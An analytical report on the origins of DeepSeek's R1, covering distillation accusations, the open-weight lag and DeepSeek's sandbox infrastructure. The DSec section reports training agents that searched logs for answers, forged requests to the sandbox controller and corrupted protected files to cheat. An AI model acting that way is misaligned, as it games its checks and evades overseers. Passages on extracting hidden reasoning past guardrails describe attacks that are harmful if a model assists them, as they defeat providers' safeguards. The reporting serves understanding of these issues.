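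Hendrycks thought that OpenAI's insights had probably also leaked slowly through conversations at San Francisco parties, including which dead ends to avoid, such as tree search. He gave no example of such a leak. DeepSeek's own account is slight evidence against the tree search detail, because its researchers reported trying tree search and giving it up. They would have had less reason to try it if they had already been told it was a dead end, though they may have run the experiment before hearing this.

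### When other companies shipped reasoning models

Other companies also produced reasoning models soon after OpenAI's announcement, as we would expect if the announcement was a decisive hint. The table shows days since 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview to users.

| Company | Model | Released | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
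| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

Five companies shipped their first reasoning models within 165 days of OpenAI's, which is unlikely to be pure coincidence. OpenAI's announcement is the obvious common cause, but better base models are another candidate. After R1's release, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies were on the early part of the scaling curve for RL, so any of them could produce such a model if it started with a strong pretrained one. He thought R1 had probably been very cheap to produce once DeepSeek had V3. On his account, several companies succeeded at about the same time because their base models had become good enough.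 Amodei was arguing for export controls on chips, and treating R1 as unremarkable helped his case. But later experiments on Qwen and Llama models support him on the importance of the starting model.

The most informative case is Moonshot, another Chinese company, which published its technical report on Kimi k1.5 the same day DeepSeek released R1. The report described RL without tree search or grading of individual steps. Neither company could have taken this from the other's paper. Two teams with the same public hint and similar resources had settled on the same simplification, which makes it less likely that DeepSeek got its method from a leak.

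A release date shows only the latest a company could have had the method, because the company may have held back a finished model. Second Thoughts reports a rumor that Google and Anthropic already had models at least as good as o3, o1's successor, and Hendrycks took Google's small Flash Thinking model as a sign of a larger unreleased one. Some of the early entries in the table were previews that fell well short of o1. Anthropic may be last in the table as much because of a server shortage or a decision to wait as because of slower research.

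Second Thoughts also raises a question for anyone who thinks replication was easy: if adding reasoning to a good model was so cheap, why had nobody else done it sooner? The most plausible reason is that companies doubted it would work. The techniques were already available in 2024, and companies began combining them at scale once OpenAI had removed that doubt. DeepSeek's prior work would then explain why it was the fastest.

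### The accusation of copying

On 28 January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. OpenAI was more careful, saying that Chinese companies were constantly trying to distill leading American models. It did not accuse DeepSeek by name, and neither OpenAI nor Sacks disclosed specific evidence (O'Brien and Chan, 2025, *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*). OpenAI also declined Nolan's request for details (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were already investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data improperly.

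The most detailed accusation came that April in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*, industry leaders told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy dozens of accounts for leading American models. An unnamed OpenAI executive wrote that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees getting around guardrails to extract "reasoning outputs". Claims Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade responses. The committee concluded that unlawful distillation was "highly likely".

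If the executive's letter is accurate, some of o1's hidden reasoning reached DeepSeek. But the executive claimed less than the committee concluded. The executive wrote that such outputs "can be used" for distillation, which is true, but did not say that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. The quoted passage doesn't include the number of outputs or any dates, so readers cannot tell whether the employees obtained them before or after DeepSeek had a working method.

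Users had meanwhile noticed that DeepSeek's models sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT. Gregory Allen, a former US defense official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, took this to mean that DeepSeek had harvested millions of ChatGPT conversations. O'Brien and Chan point out that chatbots often make things up. ChatGPT transcripts had also been spreading over the web since late 2022, and a model trained on the web would absorb them whether or not anyone intended it. Either way, the misidentification concerns where DeepSeek's models got their ordinary text, not how R1 learned to reason.

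#### What o1 let a copier collect

Distilling a reasoning model works best with its chains of thought, which OpenAI hid. Developers paid for o1's reasoning tokens but could not read them, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. A company that queried o1 in bulk would have received only final answers and short explanations.

Such answers are of limited use for building something like R1. Fine-tuning on them would teach a model to write o1's conclusions without the reasoning that led to them. They could serve as an answer key for rule-based rewards, but contest problems already come with known answers. Nolan suggests that the step-by-step form of o1's visible answers might have been enough to help train a rival. It might have helped somewhat, but an explanation tidied up for the user leaves out the false starts and corrections that made long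 reasoning valuable in the replication experiments.

OpenAI has since published an experiment, summarized in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), in which it trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students that learned from exact reasoning traces did better than students that learned from high-level summaries, even after both had some further reinforcement learning. The models were two years newer than o1, and OpenAI was defending its decision to hide the traces, but the direction of the result agrees with what outsiders found using R1's open reasoning.

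The timing further narrows the ways DeepSeek could have arrived at the method. When DeepSeek put R1-Lite online in November 2024, OpenAI had released only o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. The full o1 followed on 5 December, 46 days before R1. DeepSeek's researchers also said they had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China for ordinary testing.

Hiding the reasoning was only a partial barrier, because even a small amount of leaked text could have been valuable. The s1 experiment needed only 1,000 chains of thought, and R1's cold start only a few thousand. Someone who found a reliable way to make o1 write out its hidden text, as some users were trying to do, could have collected that many without a few hundred accounts.

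#### Why copying cannot explain R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the strongest evidence against the copying theory. DeepSeek trained it without any example answers, yet it came within two points of R1 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek maintains that R1's cold-start examples came from R1-Zero, but even if they had all come from o1, they could account for no more than that difference on the exam. The cold start mostly made R1's reasoning readable and improved its programming.

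Text from OpenAI's models could still have entered earlier, through V3's pre-training. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees for *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model, V3, had trained on the web and so had taken in whatever AI-written text was there. In the long version of *DeepSeek-R1*, they wrote that some of the crawled pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. They denied adding such material on purpose.

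This admission damages V3's reputation more than R1's. V3's pre-training text ends in July 2024, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1-preview, so the OpenAI answers in it must have come from earlier models such as GPT-4, which did not write long chains of thought. Those answers may well have improved V3's mathematics, and R1 depended on a base model that was already good at mathematics. The copying theory is fair to that extent, but the step from V3 to R1-Zero needed something else.

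Readers have to take the July cut-off on trust, but the replications provide an independent check. Outside groups matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter RL result starting from Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released one week after o1-preview, too soon for it to have been trained on o1's answers. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the *Nature* referees, made a similar argument. He told a reporter for *Nature* that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough not to need them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication", though publications can rarely prove that something did not happen.

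Most of these objections don't apply to the accusation that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for grading, because grading doesn't require seeing a model's reasoning. A model that scores answers can replace a reward rule on questions where no rule exists. R1-Zero didn't need such a model because programs checked its answers. Only R1's last training stage used learned scorers, which rated helpfulness and harmlessness. If OpenAI's models did help grade responses at that stage, they influenced those qualities far more than R1's mathematical ability.

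#### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject in a memo to the same House committee on 12 February 2026. According to Bloomberg's account in Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI warned that DeepSeek was extracting results from American models to train the next generation of R1. It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through third-party routers to hide their source. It also said that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation, as quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

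Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the most concrete accusation so far. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and claims to have traced the accounts to specific researchers there. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gives the copier a plausible chain of thought even when the real one is hidden. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that it worked as a scorer for reinforcement learning, which resembles what OpenAI had told the House committee a year earlier.

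Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total in its post, which also attributed 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, another Chinese company. The 150,000 exchanges were also only about a fifth the size of DeepSeek's supervised training set for R1. But if well chosen, they could still matter, given how much 1,000 examples had improved s1.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's 2026 statement explains how DeepSeek trained R1 in 2024. Anthropic's post doesn't mention R1, and OpenAI's memo is about R1's successor. If accurate, the statements make it more believable that DeepSeek would copy when it could, and they make the 2025 denial somewhat less credible. But DeepSeek had a working method of its own by 2026, and it could well have wanted the reasoning of a rival's newer models even if it hadn't needed that of the older ones.

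The dispute is also partly about words. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that distillation in this sense simply means prompting one model for outputs that can train another. The American companies had judged such use by competitors to be a breach of contract under their terms of service, while the House committee called it stealing. Others saw hypocrisy, since OpenAI was itself being sued over its use of copyrighted text for training.

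OpenAI's latest evidence shows that hidden reasoning can be extracted. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen that July, in which people manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking its encryption. OpenAI linked parts of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no hard evidence for the link in what OpenAI published. O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If reasoning could be extracted that often from a flagship model in 2026, o1-preview's was probably not secure in 2024 either.

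#### Whose word to trust

Everyone who has given an account of R1's origins stood to gain from a particular answer. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models that DeepSeek undercut. Anthropic also supports export controls, and argued in the same post that distillation accounts for much of the apparent progress that critics cite as proof the controls have failed. DeepSeek's reputation depends on having done the work itself. The House committee exists to investigate the Chinese Communist Party. Tunstall's employer hosts R1 and was running Open R1.

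Chen's post and DeepSeek's admission about the crawled pages deserve the most weight because each cuts against the speaker's interest. They fit an account in which DeepSeek worked out the training method with the help of OpenAI's public demonstration, starting from a base model whose web training data included some of OpenAI's text. They don't rule out deliberate copying on a small scale. DeepSeek's training data and OpenAI's account logs from autumn 2024 could show whether that happened, but neither company has published them.

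### How long the secret lasted

OpenAI's insight remained exclusive for 69 days after o1's announcement if that period ended with R1-Lite, when a rival first showed comparable scores, and for 130 days if it ended with R1. The 69-day figure is the better measure for competitors, because DeepSeek clearly had a method by 20 November 2024. Outside researchers gained little until R1, since R1-Lite came without weights or a paper, so 130 days is the better measure for them.

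Both figures count from OpenAI's public announcement, but the company had known much earlier that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was the first in this dispute to date that knowledge. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* in September 2026 that mid-2023 results from a project called RLSlow had convinced the company (Pachocki, 2026). Counting from 1 July 2023 gives much longer intervals.

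| Starting point | Days to R1-Lite | Days to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| First convincing results, mid-2023 | about 508 | about 569 |
| o1's announcement, 12 September 2024 | 69 | 130 |

By this count, OpenAI had the insight 17 months before its fastest rival and 19 months before the public. The 130 days cover less than a quarter of the longer period. Starting the count at any date between June and August 2023 would change the totals by about two months at most.

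Pachocki has an interest in an early date because it strengthens OpenAI's claim to priority, but the date is credible because rumors about OpenAI's reasoning work, under the names Q* and Strawberry, had circulated before o1. A fairer objection is that OpenAI did not yet have the finished recipe in mid-2023. It was confident then that the approach would scale, but it presumably spent part of the following 14 months finding the rewards, settings and data that made o1 work. OpenAI therefore had the finished recipe to itself for between four and 19 months, and nobody outside the company can give a more exact figure.

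In a footnote to his essay, Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning partly to prevent distillation, but that keeping the chain of thought fit for monitoring had always been the bigger priority. If so, the secret's main protection after September 2024 was largely a side effect of a safety decision.

OpenAI's 14 months of silence before its announcement may have held rivals back more than keeping the method private did afterwards. DeepSeek had published GRPO about halfway through that period, and it put a reasoning model online within 69 days of learning that the larger idea worked.

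## What closed laboratories kept, and who gained from the release

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have stayed a few months behind closed ones since January 2025. They should have caught up soon after DeepSeek's release if the recipe had been most of what closed laboratories were protecting, so those laboratories must have had other advantages. Not all of these are secrets, since a company can know that it needs ten times as many processors and still be unable to buy them.

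### How far behind open-weight models have been

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag in days. For each major open-weight release, he counted from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to the day the weights became public. He used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it puts models from different years on one scale.

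| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

R1's 130-day lag is measured from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview to users. R1 was therefore level with o1-preview on this broad index, although it matched the full o1 in contest mathematics. Llama 3.1 had been closer to the closed frontier six months earlier.

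An open model's lag is smallest on release day, because closed laboratories keep improving their models while the downloaded weights stay the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it scored 337 against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If an open laboratory released a model every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, its lag would grow from 64 to 164 days between releases and average 114 days.

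Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better, meaning that the open model won in at least 5% of resampled versions of the test results. If the open model must score strictly higher, the average rises to six months. In the October 2025 version of its analysis, Epoch AI had found an average of three months since January 2023. The increase from three to four months is smaller than the two-month difference between the rules, so it is weak evidence that the gap grew.

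*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal project that uses a different Artificial Analysis index, shows the gap shrinking from 9.8 months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 to about two to three and a half months for more recent models. It gets the V3 figure by treating V3 as equal to Claude 3 Opus. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave V3 nearly the same score as OpenAI's newer GPT-4o, which would make the lag about seven months. On either figure, the gap narrowed when R1 came out. But R1 itself narrowed it on the day of its release, before anyone outside DeepSeek could use the published methods, so the narrowing doesn't show that publishing them mattered.

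The gap is wider on specialized tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026 and by about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months in mid-2026. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

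Epoch's researchers warn that their four-month average for closed models' lead over open-weight ones may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their most capable models, so nobody outside can measure the full lead.

### Why publishing a method leaves a gap

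Computing power is the hardest advantage for a rival to copy from a paper. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Epoch argues that a published trick helps rich and poor laboratories alike. Suppose a model's ability depends on effective computing, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the method:

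$$\text{effective computing} = \text{computing} \times \text{efficiency}$$

In an invented example, a rich laboratory has 10 units of computing and a private method that triples its efficiency, while a poor laboratory has 1 unit. The rich laboratory leads by 30 to 1 in effective computing. If the method becomes public, the lead falls to 30 to 3, or 10 to 1, and sharing more methods does not reduce it further. Secrecy therefore accounts for a factor of three and computing for a factor of ten.

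Rich laboratories also learn from others' research by following the academic literature and hiring researchers from universities and smaller companies. Epoch names DeepSeek's compressed attention and GRPO as examples of good research from a company with little computing power, and OpenAI and Google could read about both as soon as DeepSeek published them. Some innovations, such as the transformer, even bring larger gains at larger scale.

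Copying also takes time. If a poorer laboratory understood a closed model's methods on the day of its release, it would still have to train a new model. That takes three months in Epoch's example, which is close to the average lag in Epoch's index. So a lag of this size could persist even if no laboratory had secret methods. In practice, poorer laboratories also have to find out what works, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs.

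Distillation is the main exception to Epoch's argument, because it helps only the laboratory that is behind. Epoch estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the computing needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. A group can distill R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch calls its evidence patchy, and the savings were far larger on the MATH test than on GPQA.

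R1 is a partial counterexample to the claim that computing power decides who can compete. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess that assumes GPT-4o was its base model. Epoch attributes the difference to reasoning training, which improved efficiency much more than most innovations do, and to the leading laboratories still working out how to use it. A laboratory with less computing power can nearly catch up while richer ones are using a new method badly, but that opportunity ends once they learn to scale it.

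### Tasks and environments

By September 2026, DeepSeek's account of what matters in training had changed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model for agents, which work through long tasks by running commands and using software. DeepSeek trained it with supervised fine-tuning, then RL, then a form of distillation, and introduced no new algorithm at any stage. DeepSeek attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to sets of tasks that were larger, more varied and easier to check.

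| | R1 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | 14.8 trillion tokens | 45 trillion tokens, including images |
| Typical RL task | A question with a checkable answer | A problem, a working environment and a way to verify the result |
| Source of tasks | Contests, exams, puzzles and software bugs | Automated pipelines fed by real use and public code |
| RL algorithm | GRPO | GRPO, with established modifications |

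For programming tasks, DeepSeek starts from public software projects and from coding sessions of its employees and outside partners. It keeps the complex sessions and those where the model did badly. Several AI agents then build each task:

1. One agent checks that the project runs in an isolated container, picks a starting point and designs the work to be done, with tests that the finished program must pass.
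2. Another agent sets up the software, writes the task description and removes traces that could give away the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task.
4. An inspecting agent reads their attempts and looks for errors, tests that do not match the description, and ways to cheat.
5. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes through the checks again.

DeepSeek also trains the model to write better tasks, rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and correct. It had published almost nothing about how it judged difficulty for R1.

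The claim about where the gains came from is somewhat uncertain. DeepSeek also used more RL computing, and its graphs show performance rising with more training steps. It could not have used that computing well without more tasks, so the separate effects are hard to measure. The new model also started from a different base model than its predecessor.

The paper does not give rivals the training tasks. The best material for them came from DeepSeek's employees and partners, and a company with many more users has more of it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead of open-weight models by running RL directly on user feedback. If so, a large part of their advantage would be their customers, whom rivals cannot get from a published paper.

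Algorithms, by contrast, are easy to pass on. DeepSeek gives the formula by which V4.1-Flash learns to reason at greater or lesser length on request. During RL, each answer loses some reward according to its number of reasoning tokens, ℓ:

$$r^{len}=-\min\Big\{C_{max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{norm}}\Big\},\qquad k(b)=k_0\,e^{-(b-b_{min})/\tau}$$

Here *b* is the requested effort, from 1 to 100, *L_norm* is a reference length and *C_max* caps the loss. Each time the requested effort rises by τ, the penalty per token falls to about 37% of its previous value. An engineer could add this penalty to an open GRPO program in an afternoon, while building hundreds of thousands of reliable tasks would take a team and a lot of computing.

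### The engineering behind agent training

An agent in training needs a computer where it can install software, edit files or start services without damaging anything else. Developers therefore give each agent a sandbox, an isolated environment that the training system can create and discard. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) describes the system that has supplied DeepSeek's sandboxes since V3.2.

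DSec offers four kinds of sandbox, from a ready-made container that runs a short piece of code to a full virtual machine that can run Android. One unit of the system has about 160 machines and serves about three million sandboxes a day. That averages 35 a second, but a single training job can request 32,000 at once, so DeepSeek built DSec to create more than 5,000 a second.

At its peak, a unit holds about 380,000 sandboxes on 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory, or about 13 sandboxes per core and 0.66 gigabytes per sandbox. This works because an agent's sandbox sits idle while the model decides what to do next, so the system can allocate far more resources than it has. DSec also shares memory between sandboxes and reclaims unused memory. It loads only the parts of each software environment that an agent opens, which cut the time to finish the work from more than an hour to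 about 35 minutes in one test with 8,192 sandboxes.

Training jobs at DeepSeek often lose their GPUs to other jobs. In earlier versions of the system, this killed the program that ran the agent, and recovery meant replaying a log of its commands. Since V4.1, that program has run outside the GPU cluster. When a job loses its GPUs, DSec freezes the sandboxes and later resumes the agents where they stopped.

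The agents caused many of the problems. Some searched system logs for leftover answers or tried to forge requests to the program that controlled the sandbox. After DeepSeek blocked access to protected files, one agent tried to swap their contents into a file it could read, which corrupted the file system and shut it down. Others downloaded newer versions of a software package to find the code they were supposed to write. If the training system counts such attempts as successes, it rewards cheating, so keeping sandboxes secure is part of making the reward correct.

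A short description of R1's method was enough for competent groups to get similar results on smaller models within about two months. DSec, by contrast, combines dozens of design choices that make sense only at a scale few organizations reach. By RAND's criteria it is hard to steal because it is complex, large and spread across many people. Publishing the design helps a company that already has thousands of processors and a reason to train agents. A university group with a few GPUs gains little from most of it, though the account of how agents cheated is useful to anyone who trains agents.

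DeepSeek built part of the system on its earlier releases. The sandboxes load their software from 3FS, the file system the company made public in February 2025. DeepSeek has also published some of the new storage components.

### How much unpublished insight is left

Any part of the closed laboratories' lead that doesn't come from computing, tasks, data or engineering would come from methods they have not published. Outsiders can't measure that part directly, but several pieces of evidence suggest it is modest.

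In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in its Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* calls it the closest that open models had come to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1. It says DeepSeek had been very quick to turn to reasoning models, while Moonshot did well by scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms, tools and environments. If a company with far fewer resources can reach third place that way, the leaders' private methods probably give them a lead of months rather than years.

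That inference has two weaknesses. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, so some of Moonshot's progress may have come from a rival's outputs, which can let a company benefit from a secret method without learning it. The comparison also covers only products on sale. OpenAI had convincing results on reasoning 14 months before it announced o1, and a ranking of public models during that time would not have reflected them.

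DeepSeek's own evaluations have the same limit. Its researchers judged V4.1-Flash's base model by how well it predicted private documents and code. This test needs the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text and can't be run through an API, so they could compare the model only with DeepSeek's earlier ones. Nobody outside a closed laboratory can therefore say how much of that laboratory's lead comes from pre-training.

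Independent scores are also less favorable than DeepSeek's claims. The company says V4.1-Flash matches closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks but trails them on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, gives it 33 points. That is second among the open models but well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 and was about three months behind the closed leader. V4.1-Flash is much smaller, with 16 billion active parameters to Kimi's 104 billion, so its lower score may partly reflect DeepSeek's decision to make it cheap to run.

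### Who built on V3 and R1

Chinese companies changed course most visibly. Several followed DeepSeek in releasing weights, according to Epoch, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason. Lambert (2026) lists the key open-weight releases since 2023 in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture. Two of the eight from 2023 and 2024 were Chinese, both from DeepSeek, compared with eight of the nine that followed R1 up to August 2026. R1 does not explain the whole change, because Alibaba had released the weights of many Qwen models before it. ByteDance and StepFun also worked on the training method, in DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero.

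V3's general design, a mixture of experts that uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token, also became normal. Of the 11 open-weight models that Artificial Analysis lists with their details, ten are mixtures of experts that use between about 3% and 10%. They come from China, the United States and France, and from the institute that publishes K2 Horizon. DeepSeek did not invent mixtures of experts, so the list can't show whether its approach spread or others reached the same conclusion.

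Western companies gained from DeepSeek's openness. Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron, Meta's scaling study and Hugging Face's Open R1 all drew on its work. More than 20 companies, including the American company Baseten, sell access to V4.1-Flash on their own machines. They can do this because DeepSeek releases the model's weights, and they don't need to know how DeepSeek trained it.

Universities had the least access to these methods before the release, and they used it to run the experiments on length bias, pass@k and faithfulness described earlier. They gained most in work that needed only a small model. Companies kept their lead in building large models, and competition among them is severe. Interconnects describes 2025 as a year of explosive growth in open-weight models, with adoption concentrated on very few of them. It expects closed models to keep opening up more valuable tasks while open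 models catch up.

DeepSeek may also have benefited from publishing its methods. Liu and colleagues had shown that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards distorts GRPO. In training V4.1-Flash for different levels of effort, DeepSeek subtracts the group's average reward and describes no such division. The paper also has a section on reducing length bias, the other flaw outside researchers had criticized. DeepSeek may have arrived at these changes independently, but publishing GRPO allowed other people to look for the flaws.

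### What closed laboratories disclosed afterwards

Closed laboratories released more weights after R1, but generally for models well below their best. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5 without its weights two days later. Epoch's index puts gpt-oss-120b at 140.8, with an uncertainty range of 135 to 148, and GPT-5 at 150.0. The open model was about level with o3-mini, which OpenAI had begun selling that January.

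Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model released in April 2026, has 31 billion parameters and a licence that restricts its use. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was almost six months behind the best closed models.

Other companies became less open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but Meta released its Muse Spark model without weights in April 2026. The company said around then that it planned to offer open versions eventually, and Lambert's October lecture lists Muse beside Llama among the open-weight families. Alibaba now sells larger models such as Qwen3-Max only as a service. A company's openness seems to depend on its market position at least as much as on any lesson from DeepSeek.

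Most laboratories continued to keep their training recipes private. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The best-known exceptions are research projects such as the Allen Institute's Olmo. Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. Stanford gave OpenAI low marks for its disclosures about o3 and o4-mini, which suggests that R1 did not change the company's disclosure policy for its main products.

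People who download OpenAI's gpt-oss can also read its chain of thought, which let outsiders include it in tests of faithfulness. But OpenAI kept the reasoning of its flagship models hidden and made it harder to extract.

Closed laboratories became more willing to describe particular events. Google reported a training run in which a penalty accidentally reached the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's chief scientist said when the company first got convincing results on reasoning. These accounts help safety researchers and historians, but neither would let a reader train a model.

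### The arguments over restricting recipes

The best argument for keeping training methods secret is RAND's point that people can apply them cheaply. Someone who learns a method can use it on any downloadable model, and no developer can recall the result. A method can also be easier to steal than a base model's weights, because the weights fill a very large file while R1's main idea, for example, fits on a page.

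The abilities at stake now extend beyond mathematics. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but Firefox users had not yet received them. Delaying the spread of strong training methods gives defenders more time to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. The protection would be temporary, because once an open model has this ability, people can use it to exploit any later fix that reaches users too slowly.

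Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development internationally, and they consider restrictions on publishing research that makes AI more capable. Algorithms matter to such a plan because governments would probably enforce it by controlling computing power. If a treaty limited the computing power used in a training run, a new method that halved the computing needed for a given ability would have the same effect as doubling the limit. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe can reasonably accept a large loss of research to prevent it.

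In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo takes nearly the opposite view of what is practical. He argues that regulators can't rely on keeping ideas of this kind scarce, because they leak and others rebuild them quickly. Rivals followed o1 fast enough to support his argument. Epoch gives another example from biology, where a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

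In both cases, however, the developer had already shown that it could be done, and secrecy protects an idea best before that point. Restricting papers after a product launch would therefore delay competitors less than advocates of secrecy might hope. Restricting the product as well would delay them longer, but few companies would accept that voluntarily.

A restriction on publishing would also be hard to target. It would be most effective for large engineering systems such as DSec, which are difficult to memorize or to infer from a finished model. But the paper that describes DSec also contains warnings about how agents cheat. Other developers need this information, and a ban would have kept it inside DeepSeek.
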